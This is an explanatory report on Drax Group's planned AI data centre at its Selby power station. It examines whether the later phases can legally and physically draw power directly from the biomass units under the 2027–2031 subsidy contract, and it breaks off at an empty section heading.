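# Powering the later phases of the Drax data centre directly from the power station

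## The data centre plan and the power station

Drax power station, near Selby in North Yorkshire, is the largest in Britain. It used to burn coal and now burns mostly imported wood pellets. On 3 November 2026 its owner, Drax Group, announced a plan to build a data centre on the station's land with Brookfield, a Canadian investment company, and Radiant, Brookfield's UK business for AI infrastructure. A data centre is a building full of computers that run day and night. The biggest, built for artificial intelligence, use as much electricity as a city.

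The first part of the Drax data centre would buy its electricity from the public grid, as large customers normally do. Sometime between 2028 and 2031, the site would start to take power directly from the power station's generators. That supply does not yet have a consent, a price or a customer.

### What the partners announced

The plan has three phases. Drax's stock market statement, *Strategic partnership for GW-scale data centre*, gives their sizes and dates. *Drax plans a £20B AI data centre at Britain’s largest power station* (Stan, 2026) reports where the electricity would come from. The sizes are in megawatts (MW), a measure of the power a site draws or produces at one moment. A thousand megawatts make a gigawatt (GW).

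| Phase | Size | Target date | Source of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 100 MW | Operating from the first quarter of 2028 | The public grid |
| 2 | A further 500 MW | Between 2028 and 2031 | The station's generators, under a long-term contract |
| 3 | No figure; at least 400 MW if the total is to pass 1 GW | After 2031 | The station's generators |

In Phases 2 and 3, power would go from the generators to the data centre without first passing through the meter where the Drax site joins the public grid. Engineers call this direct supply "behind the meter". Phase 1's power would pass through the meter, an arrangement Drax called "front-of-the-meter" in an update before the November announcement.

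In the November plan, the first 100 MW draws on the grid, although some earlier reports described it as bypassing the grid. Loose wording may be part of the reason. Electrical Review's *Drax plans to co-locate biomass plant with 100MW data centre* used "co-locate", which means only that the two share a site. On the day of the announcement, Hunt (2026) wrote in *Drax unveils £20bn plans for new data centre* that Drax would power the facility from surplus capacity at the plant, but did not distinguish between the phases.

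The sizes of the later phases are somewhat uncertain. Drax's web page *Enabling the UK's digital future* describes Phase 2 as an ambition to "ramp up to 500MW", which would mean 500 MW on the site in 2031 rather than 600 MW. The stock-market statement adds the 500 MW to the first 100 MW, so 600 MW is the better reading. It is also unclear whether the figures cover the whole site or only the computers. Stan writes of "computing capacity", and if that is literal, cooling and other equipment would push the site's draw higher.

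Nexithon Technologies' *Drax Turns a 4 GW Grid Connection Into a £20 Billion AI* (2026) describes how the partners divide the work. Drax supplies the land, integrates the data centre with the power system and handles the planning application. Radiant handles the design, finds the customers and runs the commercial side. The capital comes from a joint venture announced in 2025 by Brookfield and Qai, a subsidiary of the Qatar Investment Authority, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. Under this arrangement, Drax is mainly a landlord and power supplier, but its press release, published in Biomass Magazine as *Drax, Brookfield, Radiant and Qai announce £20 billion partnership*, describes the partners as jointly developing, delivering and operating the site.

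Brookfield estimates that total investment, including computer chips, could exceed £20 billion, of which £2.5 billion would go into Phase 1. That is about £25 million per megawatt for Phase 1 and about £20 million per megawatt for a 1 GW site. The other £17.5 billion or so would go into later phases, which depend on direct supply from the power station. The partners have agreed to develop a project, but they will not be committed to spending either sum until they make their final investment decisions.

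Before then, Phase 1 also needs planning permission, regulatory and network approvals, an acceptable tenant, and commercial agreements that the partners have yet to negotiate. Radiant intends to sign up its main customers before construction starts. In early November, Drax was still preparing the first planning application and expected to begin public consultation that month. No tenant had emerged by early December 2026. Drax raised its profit targets as far out as 2031 in an investor update on 23 November, but Rahman (2026) mentions neither a tenant nor a planning application in an account of the update, *Drax broadens energy generation portfolio as demand expected to soar*.

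Those conditions all apply to the phase that needs no direct supply. For Phase 2, the government and a public body must also agree before Drax can divert up to 500 MW of supported capacity to a data centre.

### The station and how it earns its money

The station has four biomass units of about 645 MW each, 2.6 GW in total. Its grid connection is larger, at about 4 GW, and dates from when the station burned coal. The estate covers more than 1,000 acres beside one of the country's biggest substations and already has cooling systems. Phase 2 would take a little over three-quarters of the output of one biomass unit. A 1 GW data centre with its first 100 MW supplied by the grid would take the output of about 1.4 units.

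A plant can stand idle, so the energy it produces over time is measured separately from its capacity, in megawatt-hours (MWh). A data centre that draws a constant 100 MW uses 2,400 MWh in a day and 876,000 MWh in a year, or just under 0.9 terawatt-hours (TWh; 1 TWh is a million MWh). The station generated a record 15.0 TWh in 2025, according to Drax's *Full year results for the twelve months ended 31 December 2025* (2026). If all four units had run at full power all year, they would have generated about 22.8 TWh. The station's load factor, the share of its possible output that it actually produced, was therefore about 66%.

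Drax says it produced 6% of the UK's electricity in 2025, but the figure appears to cover the whole group, which also owns hydroelectric plants. The law firm Slaughter and May (2025), which advised Drax on its newest support contract, put the power station's share alone at 5% for 2024, which is large for a single site.

A baseload plant produces at a steady, high rate around the clock. A dispatchable plant's operator can turn output up or down as the system needs, which isn't possible with a wind farm on a still day. Drax's units are about to move from something close to baseload operation towards dispatchable operation. Under the support contract that starts in April 2027, Drax will provide about 6 TWh a year. If the station generates nothing else, its load factor will be roughly 26%, compared with 66% in 2025.

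The drop explains what Will Gardiner, Drax's chief executive, meant when he told Stan's readers that the data centre site could serve customers from "existing and underutilised generation capacity". Averaged over a year, he is right, because from 2027 the units will have many hours in which no supported output is due from them. But a data centre needs power in every hour, including the cold, windless evenings for which Britain pays to keep dispatchable plant, when the units may have no capacity to spare.

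Support matters because burning wood pellets is expensive. Three of the four units earn certificates under the Renewables Obligation, an older scheme that requires electricity suppliers to buy these certificates from renewable generators. The fourth has a Contract for Difference (CfD). Both arrangements end in March 2027.

A CfD sets a "strike price" for each megawatt-hour, and payments depend on the gap between that and a market reference price. Drax's present contract has a strike price of about £147 for the year to March 2027. If the reference price is £80, the generator sells its power in the market and receives a top-up of £67 for each megawatt-hour. If the reference price is £160, the generator pays back £13. In both cases its income stays near the strike price, and the other party to the contract, the government-owned Low Carbon Contracts Company (LCCC), bears the risk of price changes.

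In November 2025 Drax and the LCCC signed a new CfD covering all four biomass units from April 2027 to March 2031 (the 2027–2031 contract), as Drax's *Low-carbon dispatchable CfD contract agreement* (2025) announced. As a signed contract with a public body, it is a firmer commitment than the data centre plan, which has a partnership agreement and target dates.

In Phase 2, the data centre would buy electricity under a power purchase agreement (PPA), a long-term contract with a particular generator. The customer pays the generator a price the two negotiate, whereas CfD payments pass between the generator and the LCCC. Drax has announced no PPA for the data centre, and the price probably can't be settled yet because the data centre has no tenant.

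The station has no support contract beyond March 2031, so direct supply matters to Drax for more than the extra electricity sales. Gardiner told Bloomberg, as Stan reports, that Phases 2 and 3 would lock in the station's future "for another 50 years". He did not say this of Phase 1, which would draw power from the grid and so does not need the station to keep running. JPMorgan analysts similarly said the deal could raise expectations that the station will operate beyond the end of its subsidy, Nexithon Technologies reports. Drax shares rose 8.5% on the morning of the announcement.

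### How the plan changed

The idea began in June 2025, when the York and North Yorkshire Combined Authority, working with the University of York, announced an application to make Drax the site of an AI Growth Zone. The government scheme, launched two months earlier, was meant to give data centres better access to power and help with planning. The region's mayor, David Skaith, spoke of a path to "the world's first carbon-negative data centre". This implied the use of bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS), in which a plant burns biomass and stores the carbon dioxide underground.

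The government rejected the bid, as *UK government rejects bid for biomass-powered AI growth zone* (Harrison-Broninski, 2026) first reported on 7 October 2026. The first sign had come in August, when one of the university's pro-vice-chancellors told students campaigning against its involvement, in a letter, that Drax was no longer under consideration. Drax still announced its partnership less than four weeks after the story appeared, but the plan now goes ahead without the help that Growth Zone status would have brought.

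Drax had meanwhile been working on its own version. In December 2025, Data Centre Review's *Drax outlines 100MW data centre plan at Selby power station* (2025) reported that Drax was planning a 100 MW data centre that could open by 2027, but had not submitted a planning application. In its full-year results in February 2026, Drax said it was developing options for a 1.2 GW site with a "first goal of 100MW from 2027", subject to consents and a full assessment of the cost. In July, Drax's *Half year results for the six months ended 30 June 2026* (2026) divided the plan into phases, starting with about 100 MW, with a planning application due in the second half of the year, followed by another 500 MW by 2031 and further expansion after that.

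In November the plan gained partners with money, and the opening of the first phase slipped to early 2028 from the 2027 date that Drax was still giving in February. The 100 MW figure has stayed the same, and the full size has hardly changed, from 1.2 GW to "more than 1 GW". The project had no tenant or consents in December 2025 and still had neither a year later.

Government policy has shifted in the project's favour, though perhaps by less than it seems. The Chancellor, John Healey, set out a "British Data Centre Covenant" in his Budget a week before the announcement. Data centres that pass tests on local investment, jobs and water would get grid connections and could, where necessary, build generation on site while they wait. Drax considers that its plan fits the Covenant's criteria. However, the on-site allowance is a temporary measure for projects awaiting a grid connection, whereas Drax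 plans to use grid power first and the station's own generators later, so the Covenant does not clearly settle anything about Phase 2. Planning policy is also unfinished. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026), which applies to England, is open for consultation until 8 January 2027.

### Questions for anyone judging direct supply

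Phase 1 could succeed completely without testing direct supply from the power station. Judging Phases 2 and 3 requires answering six questions specific to those phases, and the later answers depend on the earlier ones.

1. Will the government and the LCCC let Drax use supported capacity for a data centre before the 2027–2031 contract ends, and on what terms?
2. Can the station physically do it? The units need long maintenance stops (one was out of service for a major overhaul in the summer of 2026), while the computers need power without interruption.
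3. What price would make the sale worthwhile for both Drax and a tenant, and would any of the cost fall on people who are party to neither side of the deal?
4. How much more would the station generate than it would have done without the data centre, and how much more wood and carbon dioxide would that involve?
5. Do the claims that this electricity is renewable and low-carbon stand up, given that the station is the country's largest single source of carbon dioxide and counts officially as carbon neutral?
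6. What would the rest of Britain use instead, in the hours when it would otherwise have called on those 500 MW?

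## Getting permission to use supported capacity before 2031

Drax can't set aside 500 MW for a data centre in 2028 without permission, because it has already promised that capacity under the 2027–2031 contract. Stan reports that the contract allows Drax to ask to send up to 500 MW to a data centre, and that the government and the LCCC then decide.

What they would give up depends on Drax's obligations to them. The fullest public account of these is a paper that Pocklington (2025), the most senior official at the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ), sent to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee in March 2025. It summarises the Heads of Terms, the non-binding outline that came before the contract. When Drax signed the contract in November 2025, it reported no significant changes to that outline, though the strike price had fallen. The load factors, thresholds and penalties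 below come from the outline, and the signed contract takes precedence wherever it differs.

### How the contract pays

The strike price is £109.90 per megawatt-hour in 2012 prices and rises with the Consumer Price Index, so it is higher in today's money. DESNZ (2026) agreed almost the same price, £110, with the Lynemouth biomass plant in Northumberland, and put it at £153 in 2024 prices. Drax's outline had set £113, but the two sides had agreed to adjust the price for the dollar exchange rate until they signed, because Drax planned to buy about 80% of its fuel from the United States. The rate moved in Drax's favour, which lowered the price.

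The reference price is an average of what traders pay, before a season begins, for electricity to be delivered during that season. It is set separately for summer and winter and stays fixed throughout each season. If the winter reference price is £80 per megawatt-hour and the strike price is £153, Drax receives a top-up of £73 on every supported megawatt-hour, whatever the market price when it generates. It would therefore collect £273 per megawatt-hour on a still evening when the market price is £200, and £93 on a windy night when it is £20.

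The Subsidy Advice Unit, the part of the Competition and Markets Authority that reviews large subsidies, notes in its report on the contract that the top-up tends to leave Drax short of a profitable price when electricity is cheap, but leaves it with more than it needs when electricity is expensive (Subsidy Advice Unit, 2025). The contract also limits how many megawatt-hours can earn a top-up, so Drax has good reason to save them for the expensive hours.

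A data centre, which draws the same power in every hour, doesn't fit that pattern.

### What Drax must produce

The generation collar consists of a minimum and a maximum load factor for each season. These load factors can be converted to energy using a total capacity of 2,580 MW (four units of 645 MW), with 182 days in winter and 183 in summer.

| Season | Minimum load factor | Required output | Maximum supported load factor | Supported output |
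|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter (October to March) | 33% | 3.7 TWh | 38% | 4.3 TWh |
| Summer (April to September) | 11% | 1.2 TWh | 16% | 1.8 TWh |
| Whole year | 22% | 5.0 TWh | 27% | 6.1 TWh |

(Rounding accounts for the small difference between the seasons and the yearly minimum.)

Other accounts agree with these totals. Argus Media reported that Drax estimated the minimum at around 5 TWh a year, and Drax describes the collar as about 6 TWh. Shanks (2025), announcing the deal to Parliament as energy minister, gave the yearly load factors as 22% and 27%. The narrow band between them leaves Drax free to choose whether to produce about 1.1 TWh a year of supported output.

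Each unit also has a winter minimum of 22%, or about 0.6 TWh. Individual units have no summer minimum, so Drax can leave one idle from April to September if the others make up the station's total.

If Drax falls short in a season, it pays 35% of the reference price for each missing megawatt-hour. At a reference price of £80 that is £28, so missing the winter minimum by 0.5 TWh would cost £14 million. Drax would also lose the top-up on that output. A customer willing to pay enough could still make a shortfall worthwhile, so the contract needs a stronger deterrent than a fee. If a unit produces less than three-quarters of its own minimum in more than one season, the LCCC may terminate the contract for that unit. Pocklington lists no equivalent right for missing the station-wide minimum.

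Drax can seek relief from these payments if its wood supply breaks down and other fuel would be uneconomic, or if more than one unit suffers a catastrophic outage expected to last over nine months. The usual force majeure terms for events outside its control also apply, but a promise to supply a data centre is not a ground for relief.

The contract covers capacity as well as energy. Every winter Drax must show that each unit can reach its contracted capacity, about 645 MW. If a unit can't, Drax owes a capacity shortfall payment, and a second failure lets the LCCC terminate the contract. Slaughter and May, Drax's lawyers, list the minimum capacity and generation requirements among the main differences from an ordinary renewables CfD, along with the cap on supported output and a share of profits for the LCCC.

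Under that profit share, or clawback, the LCCC takes 30% of Drax's annual profit between £160 million and £210 million, and 60% of anything above that. On a profit of £300 million, Drax would hand back £15 million from the lower band and £54 million from the upper one, £69 million in all. The final bill depends on profit over the whole four years. The Subsidy Advice Unit's main text ties the clawback to the reference price rising above the strike price, but an endnote corrects this, saying that it depends only on Drax's profit.

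The LCCC can also terminate the contract if Drax materially breaches its warranties (the formal assurances it gave about itself) or repeatedly and materially breaks the sustainability rules. Drax would then owe a termination payment. With a year left on the contract, this would be in line with the termination payment for a one-year agreement in the Capacity Market, the scheme that pays power stations to be available when the system is short, and it would be larger if more time remained. If Drax defaulted in order to serve a data centre, it would owe this payment and lose its remaining top-ups.

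### What the 27% figure limits

In February 2025 Shanks told Parliament that the government would support Drax at a maximum load factor of 27%, and that the station would be "operating less than half as often as it currently does". He said the contract's design would guarantee this, and that Drax would not generate when renewable power was abundant.

Drax is allowed to run above a 27% load factor. The figure limits only the output that earns a top-up, and Pocklington correctly describes it as the load factor "eligible for subsidy". Above that level, Drax can keep generating and sell the power at market prices. On the day it signed, it listed an "opportunity for unrestricted merchant generation above collar" among the highlights for investors. Argus Media had already noted, when the outline came out, that output might exceed the supported amount, partly because Drax was still talking about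 data centres.

DESNZ's own assessment of the subsidy overstated its terms. According to the Subsidy Advice Unit, the department said the seasonal cap and floor would require Drax to dispatch electricity only when power is most needed. Drax must generate a minimum amount each season, and the pricing rewards it for running when electricity is expensive, but Pocklington's summary lists no ban on running at other times.

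Ministers probably spoke of a guarantee because they expected unsupported generation to lose money. DESNZ's assessment relied on past and forecast figures showing that Drax would make a loss under normal market conditions without a subsidy. If that is right, the station will stop at or near the ceiling because nobody will pay enough for more. The assurance therefore depends on a forecast of prices, and a data centre could make that forecast wrong. A tenant that pays more than the cost of generation makes unsupported output worth producing in every hour of the year, including windy ones.

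A steady 500 MW comes to about 4.4 TWh a year. Added to the full 6.1 TWh of supported output, it would give the station a load factor of about 46%. The comparable figure for 2025 was 66%, so the station would no longer be running "less than half as often".

The Stop Burning Trees Coalition, in Action Network's *Stop Drax's Dirty Data Centre*, argues that Drax wants to use the rush for data centres to keep burning trees while its subsidies dwindle. A complaint that the plan departs from what Parliament was led to expect is much stronger than a claim that extra generation would break a legal limit of 27%, because no such limit exists. Shanks accurately used the words "supported to operate" when he gave the figure, but he went on to promise a result that the contract doesn't secure and that direct supply on the planned scale would probably undo.

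### How well the government argued for the contract

Anyone deciding on the 500 MW will have to revisit the original reasons for supporting Drax. DESNZ expected the subsidy to cost about £470 million a year, or nearly £1.9 billion over the term. A subsidy that large must be referred to the Subsidy Advice Unit, which reported in July 2025 after considering 14 outside submissions. The unit examines the quality of the government's reasoning but does not say whether a subsidy should go ahead, and its advice does not bind the department.

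The Unit found three parts of the case clear. DESNZ had explained that the market alone would not provide enough reliability because customers can't choose how reliable their supply is and the system operator can't cut off only those who decline to pay. The department had also considered alternatives to the subsidy, including a loan, regulation, nationalisation and buying replacement capacity. And it had shown that the subsidy would change Drax's behaviour by making generation profitable when it otherwise would not be. The Unit was also broadly satisfied that the subsidy was no larger than necessary.

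The Unit was less impressed by DESNZ's view that Drax would most likely close the plant permanently without the subsidy. It wanted evidence for this and suggested looking at Drax's internal documents. Some outsiders had pointed out in submissions that Drax once claimed it could manage without further subsidy after 2027, and the Unit thought DESNZ could explain why that no longer held.

This criticism matters more now than it did then. If a data centre would pay to keep part of the station open, it is less obvious that the whole site would close permanently without subsidy. The possibility was already known in 2025. On the day the outline was announced, Drax named data centres among the investments it might make possible. But Drax had no tenant then and still has none, so DESNZ could reasonably have declined to rely on one.

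The Unit found other gaps:

- The department needed to state more precisely what the subsidy was for. If one aim was to keep open a later conversion to BECCS, it should have considered that aim throughout, with evidence that the subsidy made conversion more likely.
- It had not properly explained how it would enforce the sustainability rules, or backed up its description of biomass as low-carbon.
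- It had said too little about the effect on competitors, such as smaller biomass plants and investors in batteries and other storage.
- Its final weighing of benefits against harms left out some of the harms and did not fully explain why the benefits were greater.

The Unit reviewed a subsidy for a station that would supply the public grid when power was scarce, and its report does not mention a data centre. Adding a large private customer with constant demand changes the station's purpose, so the Unit's approval of parts of the original case does not automatically apply to the new arrangement.

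Parliament has kept up its interest in the contract since it was signed. On 5 February 2026 the energy minister wrote about it to the House of Lords Environment and Climate Change Committee, which published the letter (DESNZ, 2026) six days later. Because the letter was written after the signing, it is worth checking for changes from the 2025 outline. Later that month a cross-party group asked the energy secretary, Ed Miliband, to review the subsidy. Their letter, *Drax internal emails and FCA investigation* (2026), alleged that newly released emails suggested Drax may have knowingly misled the government and others about its use of wood from Canadian forests. The allegation doesn't settle any question about the data centre, but it will make any new concession to Drax harder to defend.

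### Asking for the 500 MW

The data centre clause has had little publicity. It does not appear in Shanks's statement, Pocklington's summary or Drax's announcement of the signing. But on Drax's website, *Government support for low-carbon dispatchable generation from 2027* describes the support mechanism as one that "maintains the option of hosting a data centre". Nexithon Technologies says the clause is in the signed agreement and treats the permission as a contract amendment that Drax has yet to obtain. By early December 2026 Drax had not announced a formal request.

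The clause requires Drax to get permission to supply a neighbouring data centre, even though it can sell as much merchant power as it likes. The reason seems to be that direct supply would reduce the capacity available to the grid. Merchant generation uses the station in hours when it would otherwise stand idle, but a data centre would also take 500 MW on evenings when the country needs the station's full output. Drax could then send at most about 2,080 MW to the grid, instead of the 2,580 MW the contract was meant to secure.

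On that reading, Drax could probably sell merchant power to the data centre over the public grid without using the clause. The electricity would pass through the site's meter like any other merchant output, and the whole station would remain available to the system. But this is the Phase 1 arrangement, and later tenants would not get the direct connection that Drax is offering them.

The government and the LCCC must weigh value for consumers, energy security and sustainability when deciding whether to allow direct supply. Public accounts of these three tests don't include the threshold for passing, a timetable or the weight each test carries.

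The argument that supporting Drax is good value for consumers starts with a claimed saving of £170 million a year in subsidy compared with paying for new gas capacity. *Minister Shanks to ESNZ Committee 26th February* bases that comparison on replacing about 2.2 GW of "derated" capacity, the amount that planners think they can count on at peak demand. The 500 MW is just under a fifth of the station, or roughly 0.4 GW on the derated measure. If it goes to a data centre, consumers should at least stop paying for it. They may also need compensation, since replacing capacity at short notice could cost more than the subsidy they save.

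The security test applies to the same capacity. DESNZ told the Subsidy Advice Unit that, with Drax under contract, it could buy 2.2 GW less in the Capacity Market auctions for each year from 2027/28 to 2030/31. Once those auctions have been held with the lower target, the government can't easily buy the difference later. NESO also advised it that Drax is important to securing supplies in this period. A request would look more reasonable if the tenant agreed to reduce its demand on evenings when supply is tightest, or if new plant had come online sooner than expected.

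Some of the contract's sustainability rules work by withholding subsidy. Wood from primary and old-growth forests, for example, can't receive support payments. Power for the data centre might earn no support, in which case these rules would impose no penalty. Drax says that all the biomass it burns at the station will have to be sustainable under the contract. The permission could remove any doubt by applying the same rules and audits to the fuel burned for the data centre.

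### The terms that remain open

Even if the government is willing in principle, it would have to decide how the data centre's power fits into the collar, and the outcome could vary greatly. The contract measures Drax's minimum as "metered output". Direct supply bypasses the site's grid meter, but the units may have their own meters, and the published terms don't specify which reading would count. The table compares three possible treatments of the same 4.4 TWh a year.

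| Treatment of direct supply | Minimum output still due to the grid | Supported output available to the grid |
|---|---|---|
| It counts towards the existing collar | 1.5 TWh | 2.1 TWh |
| It stays outside, and the collar is unchanged | 5.0 TWh | 6.1 TWh |
| It stays outside, and the collar shrinks in proportion to capacity | 4.0 TWh | 4.9 TWh |

Counting direct supply towards the collar would be very generous to Drax. In summer the data centre would use 2.2 TWh, which is more than both the station's minimum and its supported maximum. Drax could therefore meet its summer obligation without sending anything to the grid. Unless the agreement ruled it out, Drax could also collect top-ups, paid for through household bills, on electricity for a private customer. That seems unlikely to pass a test of value for consumers.

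If the collar stayed unchanged, the public would receive as much energy as before, but Drax would have to deliver it from 2,080 MW. The maximum it could supply to the public would therefore be lower on the evenings when supply is tightest. Shrinking the collar would make the payment fairer. If the subsidy fell in line with capacity, it would drop by about £91 million a year from DESNZ's estimate of £470 million, but the lost capacity would still need replacing.

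These figures also show a conflict between two promises ministers made. Shanks said that Drax would run much less and that it would be available when the system needed it. With a constant 500 MW going to a data centre, the station's load factor could stay near 27% only under the first treatment, and the grid would then get about a third of the output it was due. Under the other two treatments, the station could run at 41% to 46% if it used all its supported output. No wording of the permission can avoid this conflict, because the data centre's demand is so large relative to the collar.

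A unit that normally sends 500 MW to the data centre might still pass the winter capacity test by reaching 645 MW on the day. Passing would show that the unit works, which is what the test is for, but would give little indication of how much power the grid could call on. The parties would also have to reduce the contracted capacity or redefine the test.

The clawback might also apply to profit from supplying the data centre. If the station made a profit of £150 million in each year of the contract and direct supply added £60 million, counting the data centre profit would bring the total to £210 million and the LCCC would recover £15 million a year. Otherwise it would recover nothing. The Subsidy Advice Unit describes the clawback as applying to Drax's "total returns", which suggests a broad definition, but the published terms do not mention data centre income. The definition would also have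 to cover transactions within the group, because the contract is with a subsidiary, Drax Power Limited, and another Drax company could conceivably collect the rent for the land, or buy the power cheaply and resell it.

The public therefore knows who decides, what the three tests are, that the limit is 500 MW, and that output above the supported maximum earns no top-up. The government has not published how direct supply would affect the minimum, the supported volume, the capacity test or the clawback. Those terms would show whether the permission was a good bargain, and the government could publish them without revealing the price a tenant pays.

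How much they matter depends on when Phase 2 starts. As recently as April 2026, Drax was describing a 100 MW data centre that might grow to more than 1 GW after 2031 (Cutler, 2026, *Drax backs outlook, continues to mull options for power station site*). That plan would have needed no permission under this contract. The plan for an extra 500 MW by 2031 appeared in July. *Brookfield plans £20bn AI data centre at Drax power station* (Sean, 2026) cites a Guardian report that Drax hopes to get the approvals for direct supply before 2031. The permission would cover 27 months if power first flowed in January 2029, but less than a year if it first flowed in the summer of 2030. In the latter case, the government might reasonably ask Drax to wait until the contract ends on 31 March 2031.

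## Connecting the data centre and keeping it supplied

If the government agrees to release the 500 MW, Drax will still have to deliver it every hour of the year. Its units sometimes break down, need long overhauls, and will often stand idle from April 2027. The effect on a tenant depends on how the data centre connects to the units.

### Three possible connections

In the simplest form of direct supply, all four units stay connected to the public grid, and a cable runs to the data centre from the station's side of the export meter. The meter records the difference between the units' output and the data centre's demand. With two units at full output and the data centre taking 500 MW, 790 MW flows to the grid. If output drops below 500 MW, the grid automatically makes up the shortfall. This makes the grid the main backup, provided the site has the right to import enough power to cover the shortfall.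 The data centre would still need its own batteries and generators in case a fault cut it off from both the station and the grid.

Drax could instead disconnect one unit from the grid and wire it to the data centre alone. The unit would then have to match the computers' demand second by second, because no other generator could absorb a mismatch. A 100 MW swing in demand is a fifth of a 500 MW load, but only about 0.2% of Britain's peak demand of around 45 GW. An isolated unit also needs backup for the whole load, from another unit or from equipment on the site. However, this arrangement needs no right to import power, and grid disturbances can't reach it.

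The nearest comparison is Kilby, a plant planned in Texas. National Grid Ventures says the 2.67 GW plant will provide "dedicated" electricity to a Microsoft data centre under a 20-year PPA, with first power due by 2028. "Dedicated" refers to who gets the power, so Kilby may still have a grid connection. Its developers can choose how many spare turbines to install, whereas Drax has four large units left over from the coal era.

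Under a PPA delivered over the public grid, the data centre is an ordinary grid customer. The generator feeds power into the grid, the data centre takes power out, and the contract matches the two on paper. If the generator stops, the computers keep running and the supplier buys replacement power. Drax's *Global Switch secures long-term renewable electricity agreement* describes a deal of this kind for a data centre operator. The deal covers about 30% of the operator's UK demand, and an earlier agreement brings the total to over 70%. This arrangement is by far the easiest to keep running, and it leaves the whole station available to the grid. But the data centre needs import capacity for its full load at all times, and it pays network charges that direct supply might avoid.

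Drax has described supplying Phases 2 and 3 directly, which could mean using units that stay connected to the grid or one that is isolated from it. In a February call with investors, Gardiner said Drax expected to use all four units for the grid when demand was high (transcribed in MarketBeat's *Drax Group H2 2025 Earnings Report*, 2026). Drax couldn't do that with one unit cut off, so the units will probably stay connected.

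Drax has not disclosed which units would supply the data centre, how much power the site could import if those units stopped, who would own the cables or what backup it would promise a tenant. Those details determine whether the supply is reliable enough to sell.

### When a unit stops

One 645 MW unit can supply a 500 MW load with 145 MW to spare, as long as the unit doesn't trip. A trip is an automatic shutdown that protects the unit from a fault, and it can cut all of the unit's output within seconds. The table shows the flow at the site's meter before and after a trip, if the units stay connected to the grid and run at full output.

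| Direct supply to the data centre | Units running | Before the trip | After one unit trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 MW | 1 | Exports 145 MW | Imports 500 MW |
| 500 MW | 2 | Exports 790 MW | Exports 145 MW |
| 1,000 MW | 2 | Exports 290 MW | Imports 355 MW |
| 1,000 MW | 3 | Exports 935 MW | Exports 290 MW |

In every row, the grid loses 645 MW in a trip, so direct supply doesn't make the loss any larger than it would be without the data centre. However, the site may need to import power.

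A second unit can remove that need only if it is already running with enough output to spare. Suppose two units share the 500 MW equally and nothing goes to the grid. If one trips, the other must raise its output from 250 MW to 500 MW, which takes minutes, and the grid has to supply the shortfall in the meantime. A cold unit can't cover the shortfall because a boiler of this size takes hours to start.

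Overhauls last much longer. In April, Drax's *Trading Update* (2026) announced a major planned outage on one unit that summer. At the end of July the work was still under way, and Drax expected to finish it in August. With one unit out, the station had three left, with a combined capacity of 1,935 MW. Any one of them could have supplied a 500 MW data centre, with the other two in reserve. If the data centre had relied on an isolated unit, and that unit had been the one being overhauled, Drax would have needed another source for the whole load until the work was done.

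On-site equipment can't realistically cover a long overhaul. Over eight weeks, a 500 MW data centre would use about 0.67 TWh, and diesel generators would burn roughly 3 million litres a day to supply it. Drax's battery projects and contracts elsewhere in Britain, about 710 MW in all, will store some 1.8 GWh, enough to run the data centre for a little over three and a half hours. The station also has three small gas turbines, but Drax has provisionally committed them to the Capacity Market for the year from October 2029, in the middle of the Phase 2 window. The only practical backups during an overhaul are another biomass unit and the grid.

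The margin is much smaller at 1 GW. In February, Gardiner planned 500 MW of direct supply in Phase 2 and 600 MW or more in Phase 3, so a 1,000 MW load is slightly less than he planned. Two units must run at all times to serve it. During an overhaul like the one in 2026, only one other unit would be available. If that third unit were cold when one of the two running units tripped, the data centre would be 355 MW short for hours. Once the third unit had started, the station would have no spare until engineers repaired the tripped unit or finished the overhaul.

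Extra units don't protect against the failure of something they all share, such as the fuel-handling system or the substation. The grid connection can also fail. In December 2025 a fault in the Scottish network company's equipment cut off two of the four units at Cruachan, Drax's pumped-storage plant in Argyll, and in July Drax expected the outage to last into 2027. A tenant that can't tolerate interruption should ask for two separate routes into the data centre, and enough on-site generation to keep essential equipment running if both fail.

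### A steady customer for a stop-start station

The data centre's constant need for power conflicts with how Drax plans to run the station from 2027. When electricity demand is low, Drax intends to stop generating and buy back, at a lower price, power it has already sold, but the data centre would still need its 500 MW.

The generating units can cope with steady running. They ran steadily much more in 2025, and continuous running avoids the wear of repeated starts. But Drax is reorganising around a station that runs less. In February it was consulting on cutting more than 350 jobs across the group, and it wants to save over £150 million a year by 2027, partly because the station will produce less. To supply the data centre directly on top of the full output in its contract, Drax would need enough staff, fuel deliveries and maintenance slots for both.

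Drax might not run a unit for the data centre all the time. If the units stay connected to the grid, Drax could shut them all down on windy nights and let the data centre import cheap power, which would suit the station's new role much better than running a unit constantly. But the site would need import capacity for its full load, and a tenant told that its power came straight from Drax would sometimes be getting the ordinary grid mix. Drax has not said whether it intends to operate this way.

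The data centre also has to be large enough to keep a unit running, because a steam unit can't burn steadily below a minimum output. When Dominic Nash, a Barclays analyst, asked whether the first 100 MW could move behind the meter later, Gardiner replied that 100 MW was not enough to "effectively support a full unit". That is less than a sixth of one unit's capacity. He didn't rule out the move, but said Drax would have to structure the deal to manage that risk.

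At a demand of 500 MW, the problem is smaller but remains. If each unit's minimum output were 40% of its full output, or 258 MW (a figure chosen for illustration), two units sharing the load would have to produce at least 516 MW. The extra 16 MW could go to the grid. A unit isolated from the grid couldn't export its surplus, so if the computers' demand fell to 200 MW, it would have to waste steam or shut down.

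That could happen quickly, because the power demand of AI computing is steady only on average. Drax's *Power alone won’t unlock the next generation of AI data centers* explains that tens of thousands of processors can raise or lower their demand almost together when a training run starts, pauses or finishes. Meta recorded these swings while training its Llama models, and research on very large clusters puts them at tens to hundreds of megawatts. A wood-fired boiler can't adjust its output fast enough to match changes that happen within seconds.

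Batteries can smooth swings in the computers' demand without storing much energy. Covering a 100 MW swing for 30 seconds takes less than 1 MWh. Supplying 500 MW for eight hours while a cold unit starts takes 4,000 MWh, so a battery sized for smoothing may be almost useless as backup for the power station.

Flexible computing could help with both problems. Over five days in December 2025, National Grid, which owns the transmission network in England and Wales, tested a cluster of 96 Nvidia processors at a London data centre. Drax reports that the cluster responded to more than 200 simulated requests and cut its power use by up to 40%, while its highest-priority work kept 98.8% of its normal performance. In the 1 GW case, a 40% cut after one unit tripped would reduce demand to 600 MW, which the remaining unit could supply by itself.

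However, the test cluster had only 96 processors and probably drew about a ten-thousandth of the power a gigawatt data centre would. Its response to brief requests is also weak evidence of how a data centre would handle weeks of reduced computing during an overhaul. A tenant training models could postpone some work, but one answering customers' questions would have less freedom to do so. Since no tenant has signed, Drax can't yet know how much flexibility it will get.

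### Planning permission and the Data Centre Covenant

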